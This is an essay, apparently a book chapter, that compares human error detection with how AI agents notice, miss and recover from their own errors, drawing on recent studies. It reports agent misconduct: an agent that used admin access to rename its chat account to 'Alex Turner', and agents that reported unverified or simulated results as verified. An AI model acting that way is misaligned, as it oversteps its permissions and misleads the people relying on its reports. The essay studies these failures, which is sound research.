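Logan and Crump's typists had information about their errors that they did not use when asked about them, and something similar seems to be true of language models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic inserted an unrelated word into a Claude model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model typically said that the word was an accident.

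This result might only show that the model detected a word that didn't fit the text. Lindsey therefore repeated the test after changing the model's internal activity from before the word appeared, adding a pattern that represented the word. The model was then more likely to accept the word as its own choice, although the visible text was the same, so its answer evidently depended partly on its earlier internal state. This is the kind of comparison between an intention and an action that psychologists propose people make, though Lindsey found such abilities unreliable in models.

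The model in this experiment was answering a direct question about the word. In Tsui's experiment, nobody asked the models about the inserted errors, and they often continued without correcting them. A model might therefore be able to tell that it had not meant to write something and still not correct it.

Anqi Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), trained a probe on a model's internal activity to predict whether an answer the model had reached partway through its reasoning was correct. When they stopped the model as soon as the probe gave an answer a high probability of being correct, the model wrote 24% less and was no less accurate. When not stopped, the model apparently kept reasoning after its internal activity indicated that it had the right answer.

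The model itself may not be using this information, as with the probe that predicted when a model needed a calculator. But if the probe is accurate enough, a harness could still use it to hold back a doubtful tool call, even when nothing the model has written suggests a problem.

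## Noticing an error from its results

After the harness runs a wrong command, the agent can still notice the error from the result. In Sellen's diaries, people noticed more errors from results than in any other way. Results are especially important for noticing mistakes, because the action itself does not reveal them.

### Sellen's four conditions

Blavier and colleagues describe four conditions that Sellen thought people must meet to notice an error because its result isn't what they expected. Suppose the bookkeeper has moved the invoices into a folder with a misspelt name:

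- The person expects a certain result. The bookkeeper expects the invoices to be in the archive folder.
- The person can perceive the effects of the action. The computer can show that the archive folder is empty.
- The person watches for those effects. The bookkeeper opens the folder and looks.
- The person connects the surprise with their own action. The bookkeeper suspects a typing error instead of assuming that a colleague has moved the files.

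An expectation can be precise or vague, depending partly on how well the person knows the task. Someone who knows there are 312 invoices will notice if only 310 arrive, but someone who expects "a lot of invoices" will not. Alexander adds that people solving a problem often have no well-defined outcome in mind.

A mistake can also create a false expectation, as when the bookkeeper expected the archive to hold a calendar year's invoices. The result is then surprising only if it conflicts with something that doesn't depend on the same mistake, such as the accountant's total for the financial year.

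We can check the same conditions for an agent by reading its trajectory, although watching works differently. A person has to look at the screen, whereas the harness adds whatever a tool returns to the agent's context. An agent can therefore fail to watch either by never running the command that would reveal the error or by receiving the evidence and not using it.

### Results that look normal

Agents often have no precise expectation of what a tool will return. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice wrong results anyway. Six models worked on 24 tasks involving files, share trading, travel bookings and similar systems. In some runs, one tool call ran without an error but returned a false value in the usual format, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing. Another model then judged from the agent's next message whether it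 had treated the result as a problem.

Agents reported a problem in 58.8% of the runs with a false value, compared with 91.3% when a tool returned an error message. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the call had succeeded and Kraishan had changed nothing. If agents raise such false alarms equally often when a value is wrong, they noticed the false value in only about 44% of cases, which is (58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8).

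The tool was at fault in this experiment, so the agents had no error of their own to find, but the results still help in judging whether agents have expectations that a result can violate. One of Kraishan's examples is a fuel level higher than the tank can hold, which conflicts with something the agent can know. A share price that is 30% too high may not conflict with anything the agent knows, and a person might not notice it either.

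Kraishan also told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. They noticed false values 59.6% of the time with this instruction and 60.6% without it. The instruction may not have helped because it didn't give the agents an expectation to compare the result with. Kraishan tested only one wording on one family of models, so a more specific instruction might work better.

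Models that reason at length are much better at correcting errors in their own text, but they had no such advantage here. Across all the faults, including error messages, the reasoning versions treated a result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the non-reasoning versions. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in how often they reached the right final state. Some of them may have noticed a fault without mentioning it, which Kraishan would have counted as not noticing.

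### How often agents recover

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied agents' own errors in ordinary runs. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains records of 1,259 runs with 1,403 errors, including those the agents repaired. In 986 of the runs, agents used a desktop computer to edit documents and spreadsheets, browse the web or move between applications, and in the other 273 they worked only on websites. Two language models independently marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. When the models disagreed, the researchers reviewed the whole run again and decided together.

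For each error, Duan and colleagues recorded when it began, when the agent visibly recognised it and when the agent had fixed it. In one run, an agent searching for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, then typed "SEA" there in the next step. It recognised the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site to resume the search.

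Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors in the desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 in the web tasks (32.8%). The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, although the longest took 78 and 48. When agents visibly recognised an error and went on to repair it, the recognition usually came about one step after the error, when its result first appeared in their context. The time they took to repair it varied more.

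The gap between desktop and web tasks is hard to interpret because the web runs used a different model and harness. Their records also contain no screenshots, so researchers had less evidence to confirm a recovery. The three models that worked on the desktop tasks are easier to compare. The errors per run in the table are calculated from Duan and colleagues' totals.

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors per run | Errors recovered | Unrepaired errors per run |
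|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 1.9 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 1.0 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 0.8 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 0.7 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and repaired a larger share of them. Its recovery rate was also higher on the tasks where all three models made errors, at 64.4% compared with 52.7% for Kimi and 43.8% for Claude 3.7. Kimi recovered less often than Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer errors unrepaired per run because it made fewer errors.

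The models did not all repair their errors in the same tasks. Duan and colleagues looked at tasks in which all three models made errors and at least one model repaired all of its errors. Only one model did so in 52.9% of these tasks, and all three did in 7.8%.

Recovering from an error doesn't always involve noticing it. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent neither acknowledged the error nor took any action clearly aimed at correcting it. Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that has established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, but keeps switching between the two products' pages. It eventually selects the right product, but nothing indicates that it ever recognised the switching as pointless.

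In the other 553 recoveries, the agent visibly recognized its error. These make up 39% of all 1,403 errors. That is a minimum estimate of the detection rate, since agents may also have noticed errors they failed to repair.

Agents that repaired all their errors were more likely to finish the task. Among the 727 runs with errors, agents finished 60.0% of those in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Partial repair may still help, because a run must contain at least two errors to count as partly repaired, so these runs may have been harder from the start. Easier tasks could also make agents more likely both to repair their errors and to finish.

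Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from recovering. After an agent had repaired one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. Selection could also produce this pattern, because if an agent has already repaired one type of error, it probably finds that type easy to repair.

Whether an agent will recover from an error is partly predictable when the error occurs. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict this from the task and the last five steps up to the error. Depending on the model, the program identified 59% to 75% of the errors the agent would leave unrepaired, and 70% to 72% of the errors it flagged did go unrepaired.

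### Noticing without an error message

ReInBench's figures don't show how many errors the agents noticed only because the computer displayed an error message. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, separated these errors from the ones agents noticed without such a message. They collected 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, carried out tasks in a command-line terminal or analysed biological data. People marked the first error in each run, and language models judged from the agent's later reasoning whether it ever acknowledged having gone wrong.

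In 38.5% of the runs with a first error, the agent never noticed it. In a little under half, an error message prompted the agent to notice. In only about 14%, the agent noticed the error with nothing visibly broken. Agents may have noticed some of these errors while still acting, so outcome-based detection, in the narrow sense used here, revealed at most about 14% of the first errors.

Rahman and colleagues report that agents recovered in 30.5% of runs, well below ReInBench's figure for desktop tasks. But they count a recovery only if the agent went on to solve the whole task, while Duan and colleagues count the repair of a single error. Rahman and colleagues also count a step as an error only if it takes the agent off every path that could still lead to a solution, so the flight search might not count as an error.

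Their results for software and terminal tasks show that noticing an error and recovering from it can be only loosely connected. In software tasks, the agents' reasoning overlooked the first error 76% of the time, but they solved 72% of the tasks. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the error but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests that come with software. A failing test gives the agent something specific to change, and the agent can change it without writing that it made an error. The terminal tasks may also have been harder, and Rahman and colleagues call this comparison tentative because it rests on smaller samples.

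### Evidence that agents had and did not use

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, mostly on questions that require searching for information. They looked for the point at which the runs could have been saved. An instance of Claude read each run in full and identified the earliest error that contributed to the final failure. It then looked for evidence against that error and for any sign that an agent had used the evidence.

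In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure became apparent. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the agent made the error. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), the agent either never mentioned the evidence it had received (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

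An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The flag came from the agent that had made the error or the agent coordinating the work in 17 of these runs, from a tool or a checking agent in nine, and from another agent in three. In a further 14 runs, an agent only expressed doubt, for instance by writing "please verify", and nobody followed it up.

Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong belief or other faulty state, though four removed part of it. Typically, the coordinating agent noticed that the work was repeating and changed the next action, but kept the belief that had caused the loop. The loop then returned in a different form.

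These numbers seem to contradict ReInBench, in which agents repaired about half of their errors. The main reason is that Wang and colleagues sampled only failed runs, and from each they took an error whose effects had lasted until the failure. This excluded any error that an agent had fully repaired. The method therefore almost guarantees a success rate of zero, so we can't use that rate to estimate how often agents repair errors in general.

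Agents did repair other errors in some of the same runs. People had previously marked the error they considered decisive in 88 of the runs. Claude chose a later step in 11 of these, and in most of those 11 the people had marked a real error that the agents later repaired. The two studies are therefore compatible, since agents often repair errors and the ones that ruin a run are those they failed to repair.

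The finding about unused evidence is more informative, because the method didn't guarantee it, but it still has weaknesses. Claude did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how well people would agree with it. Claude's choice of error was within one step of the human choice in 59% of the 88 runs. Claude could also read the whole run, including the failure, and evidence is easier to recognise once the outcome is known. The study includes no successful runs for comparison, and those may contain ignored evidence too. Crashes also cut short about half of one system's runs, so those agents lost any later chance to recover.

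Even an agent that notices an error may not undo it. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took tasks that computer-use agents had completed and moved the agents off course partway through. When the agents continued as usual, they seldom returned the computer to its earlier state. When they were given a description of that state and told to restore it, their success rate rose more than tenfold, so they were evidently able to go back. The test counts only a return to the earlier state as recovery, so an agent that repaired the damage another way would fail it but could count as recovered in ReInBench.

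### The agent that waited for Alex Turner

Wang and colleagues also describe a run from a simulated software company, which is not one of the 95. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it opened the user management page and changed its own account name to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, in a message addressed to Alex, and waited.

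For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply, because it mistakenly believed that it had asked Alex. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had neither copied the repository nor restored the account's name. Wang and colleagues do not explain why it changed the name, but the change might have been a misguided shortcut.

The agent did expect Alex to reply. But it apparently had no idea how long a reply should take, so even fifty turns of silence were consistent with one arriving eventually. If it had expected a reply within ten turns, continued silence after the tenth would have been a surprise.

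The agent could not tell what was wrong from the missing reply alone, because Alex might have been busy or might never have got the message. But Wang and colleagues found two tool results in the trajectory that gave evidence against the agent's belief, so it didn't need another person to tell it what had happened.

The whole time, the agent was watching for a reply rather than for signs that it had written to the wrong person. Norman's van driver, who kept saying "window" instead of "mirror", was also checking the wrong thing.

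Finally, the agent never connected the silence with its own message. It already had an explanation, that Alex had not answered yet, and each further turn of silence fit it. So a time limit alone might not have been enough, because after ten turns the agent could have sent a reminder to the same wrong colleague.

The changed account name was even less likely to surprise the agent, because the agent had meant to change it to "Alex Turner" and had succeeded. To notice the error, the agent would have had to compare the result with what the task allowed, rather than with what it had intended.

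### The delay between an error and its symptom

The result of an error may also come too late to help much. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models, working in three harnesses, on tasks in a command-line terminal. A model drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels. The labels marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

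The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no return at about step 12, and the first visible sign of the error at about step 16. So by the time the agent could notice the error, it was often too late to save the run.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that signs of trouble appear around ten steps after the error. But this is the difference between two medians, which may not match the typical delay within a run. For example, the medians for the error and the point of no return are about five steps apart, but the median gap between them in individual runs is one step. The median for the first sign also leaves out runs that never showed any.

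In one of their cases, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything. A successful move normally prints nothing either, so the agent assumed it was in the repository and built every page in the wrong place. At step 23, it tried to save its work to the repository and got an error because there was no repository there.

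This agent expected to be in a particular folder, and nothing on the screen could contradict that. Printing the current folder would have revealed the error immediately. Watching more carefully would not have helped, because the agent expected the blank output it saw.

A long delay also makes it harder for the agent to connect the surprise with its cause. At step 23, the agent must trace the message back through about twenty apparently normal steps to a command that produced no error message. Other errors may also have occurred in between. Rahman and colleagues found that in software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference may come from difficult stretches in which every step is more likely to go wrong. But if later errors result from an earlier one, an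 agent that fixes the latest visible problem may leave the original cause in place.

Many failures produce no symptom the agent can see. Rahman and colleagues judged the last step to be correct in itself in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, so the agent's final action gave no sign that the task had failed. The person who uses the result may be the first one able to notice the failure.

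### Fixation on a first explanation

An agent that is surprised by a result still has to find the right explanation. In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent realised that something was wrong but spent most of the steps after the point of no return repairing the wrong problem. These agents typically continued for another 21 steps, and their repairs made up 39% of all the steps that agents in the study took after that point. In another 15% of the failed runs, the agent mostly repeated the approach that had already failed.

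One agent had to create a shared folder in a particular place. It started its command with "sudo", a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error because the computer could not find that program. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder, but the error meant only that sudo was not installed. It eventually created the folder somewhere else, set the access rules there and inspected them. The rules were correct, so the check succeeded even though the folder was in the wrong place.

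This resembles human fixation, as when the physicians never suspected the infusion device. Blavier and colleagues cite fixation as one reason operators often fail to detect their own wrong diagnoses.

Fixated people either overlook contrary evidence or explain it away. The failed runs in Wang and colleagues' study divide in much the same way. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but changed nothing. Agents that made new plans but kept the old belief also resembled fixated people.

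The causes may still be different. People in an emergency have little time and must divide their attention between several problems, which was not true of the agents in these studies. But an agent's first explanation stays in its context, and models tend to produce text that agrees with their context. We could test how much this matters by deleting the explanation, leaving the tool results, and asking the same model for a new diagnosis. People can't delete an idea from their minds this way, which is one reason hospitals and control rooms rely on a colleague with a fresh view.

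Zhao and colleagues also examined 610 successful runs. In 71% of them, the agent recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Agents in successful and failed runs received visible signs of error about equally often (74% and 72%). Before the point of no return, agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

This difference suggests that using the evidence matters more than receiving it, but part of the difference may come from how Zhao and colleagues defined the point of no return. They placed it where an agent stopped making any progress towards a correction. In a failed run, that point may come very early, leaving the agent only a step or two in which a response would count.

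## Being stopped by the environment

Even a person who isn't checking the results of their actions will discover that they have the wrong key, because the door stays shut. A constraint that blocks a wrong action is called a limiting function. On a computer, it is usually a rule in the software. If the bookkeeper tries to move the invoices into a folder that doesn't exist, the program rejects the command and the invoices stay where they were.

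To notice an error from a surprising result, the bookkeeper has to expect a particular result and then check the actual one. A limiting function requires neither, because it stops the work. But the bookkeeper still has to recognize that their own action caused the obstacle, rather than blame a stiff lock or a faulty program.

When the environment blocks a wrong action, there is often nothing to undo, because the action never took effect. But a program that stops after moving 200 of 312 invoices leaves them divided between two folders. The obstacle can also come long after the error. One agent built a website in the wrong folder and met no obstacle until it tried to save its work 21 steps later.

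### Which errors the environment can stop

The computer can stop the slip with the folder name if its designers made it reject unknown names. In the original example, it created a new folder under the misspelt name, so the slip went through. Even a program that accepts only existing folders would miss the slip if the misspelt name belonged to another folder.

Norman describes how an error of this kind led to the loss of the Soviet satellite Phobos 1 on its way to Mars in 1988. A ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands, and the altered code triggered a test sequence intended only for use on the ground. The satellite began to tumble and never recovered. *Science* magazine had put the loss down to bad luck, but Norman blames the command language because it allowed such a small error to do so much damage.

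An input can also be valid but mean something the person didn't intend. Woods and colleagues describe an airliner that crashed near Strasbourg after the crew apparently entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The automation was in a different mode, where "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. Both instructions were valid, so nothing blocked the wrong one, and the crew had less than a minute to notice. British Airways pilots had earlier confused the same two modes, but a ground proximity warning sounded and they broke off the approach.

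Archiving the calendar year is also a valid action, and most programs would allow it. A constraint can stop such a mistake only if its designer built in the right rule. For example, if the accounting program kept a separate archive for each financial year, it would reject the first three months of the bookkeeper's invoices because they belong to an earlier year. This check would work despite the bookkeeper's misunderstanding because the program compares the dates with its own settings. That independence matters because, according to Sellen, as reported by Blavier and colleagues, people's internal feedback reveals only slips, and they discover mistakes through limiting functions or other outside information.

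When the bookkeeper forgets the email, the program has nothing to reject. The omission can block the bookkeeper only if a later step depends on the email. Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, analysed an office copier by listing what each step required. The copier wouldn't run until users inserted a plastic card and typed a budget number. But no later step depended on removing the card, and users often left it behind.

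### How a system can respond

In 1986, Clayton Lewis and Donald Norman described several ways a system can respond to an action it cannot accept. Woods and colleagues summarise five of them, and the University of New Mexico's online course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* also lists warnings. The examples in the table are invented.

| Response | For the bookkeeper | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
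| Gag | The program offers a list of existing folders and accepts no other name | The harness lets the model choose only from valid actions |
| Warning | The program points out that the folder is new and asks for confirmation | The tool runs the command and adds a warning to the result |
| Do nothing | The invoices stay where they are and no message appears | The command fails and returns no output |
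| Self-correct | The program uses the folder with the most similar name | The harness repairs a misspelt tool name and runs the call |
| Let's talk about it | The program explains the problem and offers ways to continue | The tool returns an explanation and a list of existing folders |
| Teach me | The program asks what the unknown name refers to | The harness asks the user what the name refers to |

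Gagging can prevent an invalid action without correcting the confusion behind it, as with the web agents that chose arbitrarily from a numbered list when unsure. If the system instead does nothing in response to an invalid action, the user must notice that nothing happened, so catching the error again depends on someone checking the result.

Self-correction is convenient when the program guesses correctly and tells the user what it changed. If it guesses wrongly and doesn't tell them, it lets through an error that the system would have stopped.

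Woods and colleagues point out more generally that a forcing function works only if each intention has a single acceptable action, or if the system can infer what the user intends. Otherwise, the system would have to question almost every action and would become a "nagging advisor".

A car can prevent some errors without having to infer much about what the driver intends. The University of New Mexico course describes accidents in the 1980s in which Audi cars lurched forward or backward as drivers shifted out of "park". Drivers now have to press the brake before they can shift. Hardly anyone has a good reason to shift without braking, so the rule rarely gets in the way. The Strasbourg crew's automation could not have used such a simple rule to determine which "33" they meant.

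### What stops an agent

An agent usually meets an obstacle as an error message that the harness adds to its context. The harness may reject a tool call because no tool has that name or a required input is missing. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the programming language's rules. For instance, it can report a type error when the code supplies text where a calculation needs a number. The operating system blocks commands that refer to missing files or that the agent's account has no permission to run.

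Such checks mostly concern the form of an action. Albayaydh and colleagues list seven types of tool-use error from a 2024 study called *ToolScan*. A harness that compared each call with the tool's description could reject four of them: an invented tool name, a wrong input name, an input of the wrong type, and a badly formatted call. It would usually accept a call that contained a plausible but wrong value or needlessly repeated an earlier call. It could not reject the seventh type, making too few calls, because a missing call gives it nothing to check.

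The developers of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software, tested one such check in 2024. With GPT-4 Turbo, their agent solved 18.0% of 300 tasks when the harness rejected edits that introduced syntax errors, and 15.0% when it accepted them. The difference is only nine tasks, and chance could explain part of it. Later agents have had far higher success rates, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a syntax check would help now.

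Kraishan's experiment showed that agents respond to most explicit error messages. In Rahman and colleagues' study, such messages alerted agents to roughly three-quarters of the first errors they noticed. By contrast, people noticed only 7.6% of the errors in Sellen's diaries through limiting functions.

This comparison is loose because an error message may report a failed test, which reveals a bad result without blocking any action, and because software rejects many more wrong actions than a kitchen does. Even so, these agents seem to have depended on explicit signals of failure far more than people do in everyday life, so they are likely to miss errors in environments that rarely reject wrong actions.

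### Trying the key again

An obstacle shows that something is wrong, but often not what. Lewis and Norman observed that people start correcting at the lowest level. If a key won't open a car door, people try the key again before they ask whether it is the right car.

Trying the key again first is usually sensible, because it takes a second and people put a key in badly more often than they walk up to the wrong car. But if it is the wrong car, using the key more carefully won't help, because every attempt depends on the same false belief.

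Agents also repeat actions that have failed, as in some of the runs Zhao and colleagues studied. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which software agents, as their conversations grew longer, increasingly repeated failed tool calls and reread files they had already processed.

Trying again can work, though. In the SWE-agent study, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, and after one failed edit the chance was still 57.2%. Difficult edits are more likely both to fail the first time and to keep failing, so the drop doesn't show that the first failure made later attempts worse.

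People and agents also learn different things from repeating an action. A person who tries a key again is checking whether their hand went wrong the first time. An agent that resends the same command can find out only whether something outside the agent has changed. Resending makes sense if a service was briefly overloaded, but not if the agent has asked for a file that doesn't exist.

Correcting at too low a level can even defeat the limiting function. Suppose an agent tries to move the invoices to "Archve" and gets a message that no such folder exists. If it creates "Archve" and tries again, the command will succeed, but the invoices will end up in the wrong place because the agent removed the obstacle without correcting the misspelled name.

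The mistake about the financial year can be corrected at more levels. If the accounting program rejects the January invoices, the agent could try a different command, leave out the rejected invoices, or ask whether it has misunderstood "last year". Only the last of these addresses the mistake. Leaving out the invoices would keep the wrong ones out of the archive, but the archive would still lack the final three months of the financial year. A new plan can also be too low a level of correction if it rests on the same wrong belief as the old one.

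These studies show that agents repeat failed actions, but they did not record the level at which each agent started correcting. So we can't tell whether agents are worse than people at moving from correcting the action to correcting the plan.

### When a tool accepts a meaningless input

A check that tests only the form of an input can make an error harder to notice, because the user may take acceptance as confirmation. The copier that Norman studied required a four-digit budget number but accepted any four digits, so someone could enter a meaningless number and start copying. The machine also gave users a chance to check the number before confirming it, and 10% of those in the sample ignored that chance.

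Wang and colleagues found similar cases among agents. Some agents passed a placeholder to a tool, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" in place of the code that gives access to a map service, and the tool reported success. A rejection would have given the agents a reason to look for the real code, but the success message gave them a reason to continue.

A report of success can also describe the wrong event. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, a relief valve stuck open after the control system signaled it to close. Norman explains that the control panel showed the valve as closed because the indicator monitored the signal rather than the valve. A high temperature beyond the valve suggested that it was open, but a small leak that the operators already knew about could also explain the temperature.

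An email tool would have the same flaw if it returned "sent" as soon as it passed the message to another program. The agent would meet no obstacle, and the result would match what it expected.

### When a stop never reaches the agent

A person whose key won't turn can feel the resistance. Information about an obstacle reaches a model only if the harness adds it to the context, and the harness may end the run instead.

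Wang and colleagues found this problem in a public dataset of failed runs. Fifty-eight of the runs came from Magentic-One, a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs others that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. The orchestrator regularly calls the model to review the team's progress. In 26 of the 58 runs (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected one of these calls, which ended the run. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

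Wang and colleagues found the crashes by searching the raw records, so this finding doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the agents' behaviour. They found no crashes in the dataset's other 126 runs, which came from a different system.

The filter stopped the action, but no agent had a chance to respond, so the orchestrator couldn't rephrase its request or try another approach. It also lost the progress review in which it might have noticed other errors. A rejection by a content filter doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has made an error, since a filter can block harmless text.

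The invented answers also hid the crashes from people who studied the runs later. The dataset labels each failure with the agent responsible. For the 25 runs with an invented answer, that label is the orchestrator in four and another agent, usually the one browsing the web, in 21. Those agents may have made real errors before the crash, but they didn't write the answers that counted as wrong. A program that learned to attribute these failures to the web-browsing agent would score well on the dataset but miss what ended the runs. Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluations report runs ended by the harness separately from agents' errors.

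## Routine checks and forgotten steps

When the bookkeeper forgets to email the accountant, nothing blocks the work and no result looks odd. The accountant may eventually complain, but until then the bookkeeper can find the mistake only by remembering the email or by going back over the job.

In Sellen's diaries, people discovered lapses through reminders, unmet goals, and reviews of what they had done. Blavier and colleagues explain how an intention comes back to mind by drawing on research into prospective memory, which is memory for things a person means to do later.

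### Remembering too late

Blavier and colleagues describe a model of prospective memory that Ellis published in 1996. In this model, the bookkeeper first forms an intention about what to do (email the accountant) and when (after archiving the invoices). They have to keep it in memory while they archive the invoices. During the period when the email would still be on time, the intention has to come to mind, and the bookkeeper has to recognise that this is the moment to act. They then send the email and evaluate the outcome.

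If the intention comes to mind only after that period, the bookkeeper discovers the lapse. On this account, discovering a lapse is ordinary remembering that happens too late, so whatever helps people remember on time should also help them notice that they forgot.

An intention can come to mind because of something in the surroundings or without any obvious cue. In a week-long study from 1996, Sellen and others gave people tasks to remember and had them signal with an electronic badge whenever they thought of one. These thoughts were prompted by the surroundings more often than they came spontaneously or through deliberate recall. Other studies suggest that breaks between activities are important, which would fit the engineer who remembered the oil filler cap while resting in the crew room.

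Unfinished goals also seem to stay active in memory. The psychologist Kurt Lewin thought that an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person fulfills the intention. In later experiments, people responded faster to material about a task they still had to do than to neutral material or material about a cancelled task. But this effect depends on whether the person feels that the task is finished, so a bookkeeper who wrongly believes the job is done has no unfinished goal on their mind.

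People therefore also need to keep track of which intentions they have carried out. Someone who misremembers whether they sent an email will either leave it unsent or send it twice. Omissions were more common than repetitions in a 1978 study by Wilkins and Baddeley. Koriat and others suggested in 1990 that people are more likely to omit an act they have planned in detail, which would make sense if they sometimes confuse imagining an act with doing it. When asked whether they have done something, people tend to look for its result, such as sugar in the coffee, rather than search their memory. The bookkeeper can likewise check the sent folder, but needs something to prompt the check.

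### Why checks reveal more in a cockpit

A routine check gives people a reason to look for errors even when they suspect nothing. In the laboratory, such checks revealed few errors. In Allwood's study, they revealed 2% of execution errors and 5% of solution-method errors, and in the database study, they revealed no more than 10% of any kind of error. But routine checks revealed nearly half of the lapses that airline crews noticed themselves.

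One likely reason is that airlines require pilots to make checks, while Allwood's participants could choose whether to look over their work. An instruction to check also made a difference in Allwood and Montgomery's experiment.

The types of error also differed. Most errors in Allwood's study were execution errors, which often produced a strange number that people noticed without a check. Lapses were the most common errors in the reports that Alexander analysed. Pilots are interrupted often, and Alexander found that interruptions, for example by a flight attendant, contributed to 20 lapses and no slips.

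Alexander's reports probably exaggerate the contrast. They leave out most errors that pilots corrected at once, so they overrepresent errors that took longer to notice, as those found in a routine check often do. Alexander also points out that pilots who caught their own lapses did not necessarily do so in time.

Even so, checks should work well against lapses because they don't depend on remembering the forgotten step. A pilot who checks the altitude compares it with what it should be, so a missed action shows up as a wrong altitude. This works only for the items the pilot checks, so a step missing from the checklist can still go unnoticed.

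### Reminders and to-do lists for agents

An agent can keep an intention for as long as the harness leaves it in the context. But *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes keeping an intention from recognising when to act on it, and an agent can fail to recognise the moment while the instruction is still in its context. An agent also has no equivalent of resting in the crew room, because the model computes nothing between calls. Once the harness ends the run, the agent cannot remember the email unless someone starts it again.

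*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested how well agents carry out delayed tasks. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, went through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chose an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decided whether any of its pending tasks were due. Some tasks were due at a set time and others after an event, and a few changed or were cancelled during the week. The agent could learn about some events only by checking a source such as its email.

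Liu and Gabriel scored the agents with F1, which penalises both missed actions and actions taken when they were not due:

F1 = 2 × correct actions ÷ (2 × correct actions + wrong actions + missed actions)

For example, an agent that carries out six of ten due tasks and takes two wrong actions scores 12 ÷ (12 + 2 + 4), or about 67%. The best setup in the experiment, which let the agent turn on periodic reminders to consider checking its sources, scored 65.1%. A to-do list that the agent updated at every step came second with 62.8% and led to fewer wrong actions. Both did better overall than the same models without help.

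More reminders weren't always better. When the harness issued one every 30 simulated minutes, agents handled changed and cancelled tasks better than in any other setup, but they took many wrong actions, and the score fell to 57.8%. They also did best in this setup on tasks that depended on a source other than the clock, but they completed only 15.8% of those on time, so a reminder to check evidently doesn't ensure that an agent checks the right source.

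It may help to have ordinary code maintain the list, which the agent had to do itself in *PM-Bench*. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) stored each intention as a record and used code to track its status, so the model only had to interpret the current situation. This method produced the best results so far on the same test, and small models using it outperformed the larger models in Liu and Gabriel's setups.

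A list of required steps also means the model doesn't have to notice a gap. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at identifying what was missing from a text, and worse when less was missing. They improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap. The proposed explanation is that a model works by attending to pieces of text, and a gap has no text to attend to.

Newer results are consistent with this. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. They flagged wrong answers more often than correct ones. But when an answer was missing, they added it no more often than they made the same addition to a complete list. More capable models added answers more often but were no better at finding the missing ones.

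A placeholder can't be used in practice, because whoever inserts it must already know where the gap is. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on errors in clinical notes, recommends listing what a note should contain and asking whether each item is there. A checklist works the same way, because "Has the accountant been emailed?" is easier to answer than "Is anything missing?"

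### Checking a solution before finishing

Self-verification is an agent's check of its own solution before it declares the task done. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well it works. Ten models each attempted 89 command-line tasks three times, without being told to verify their work.

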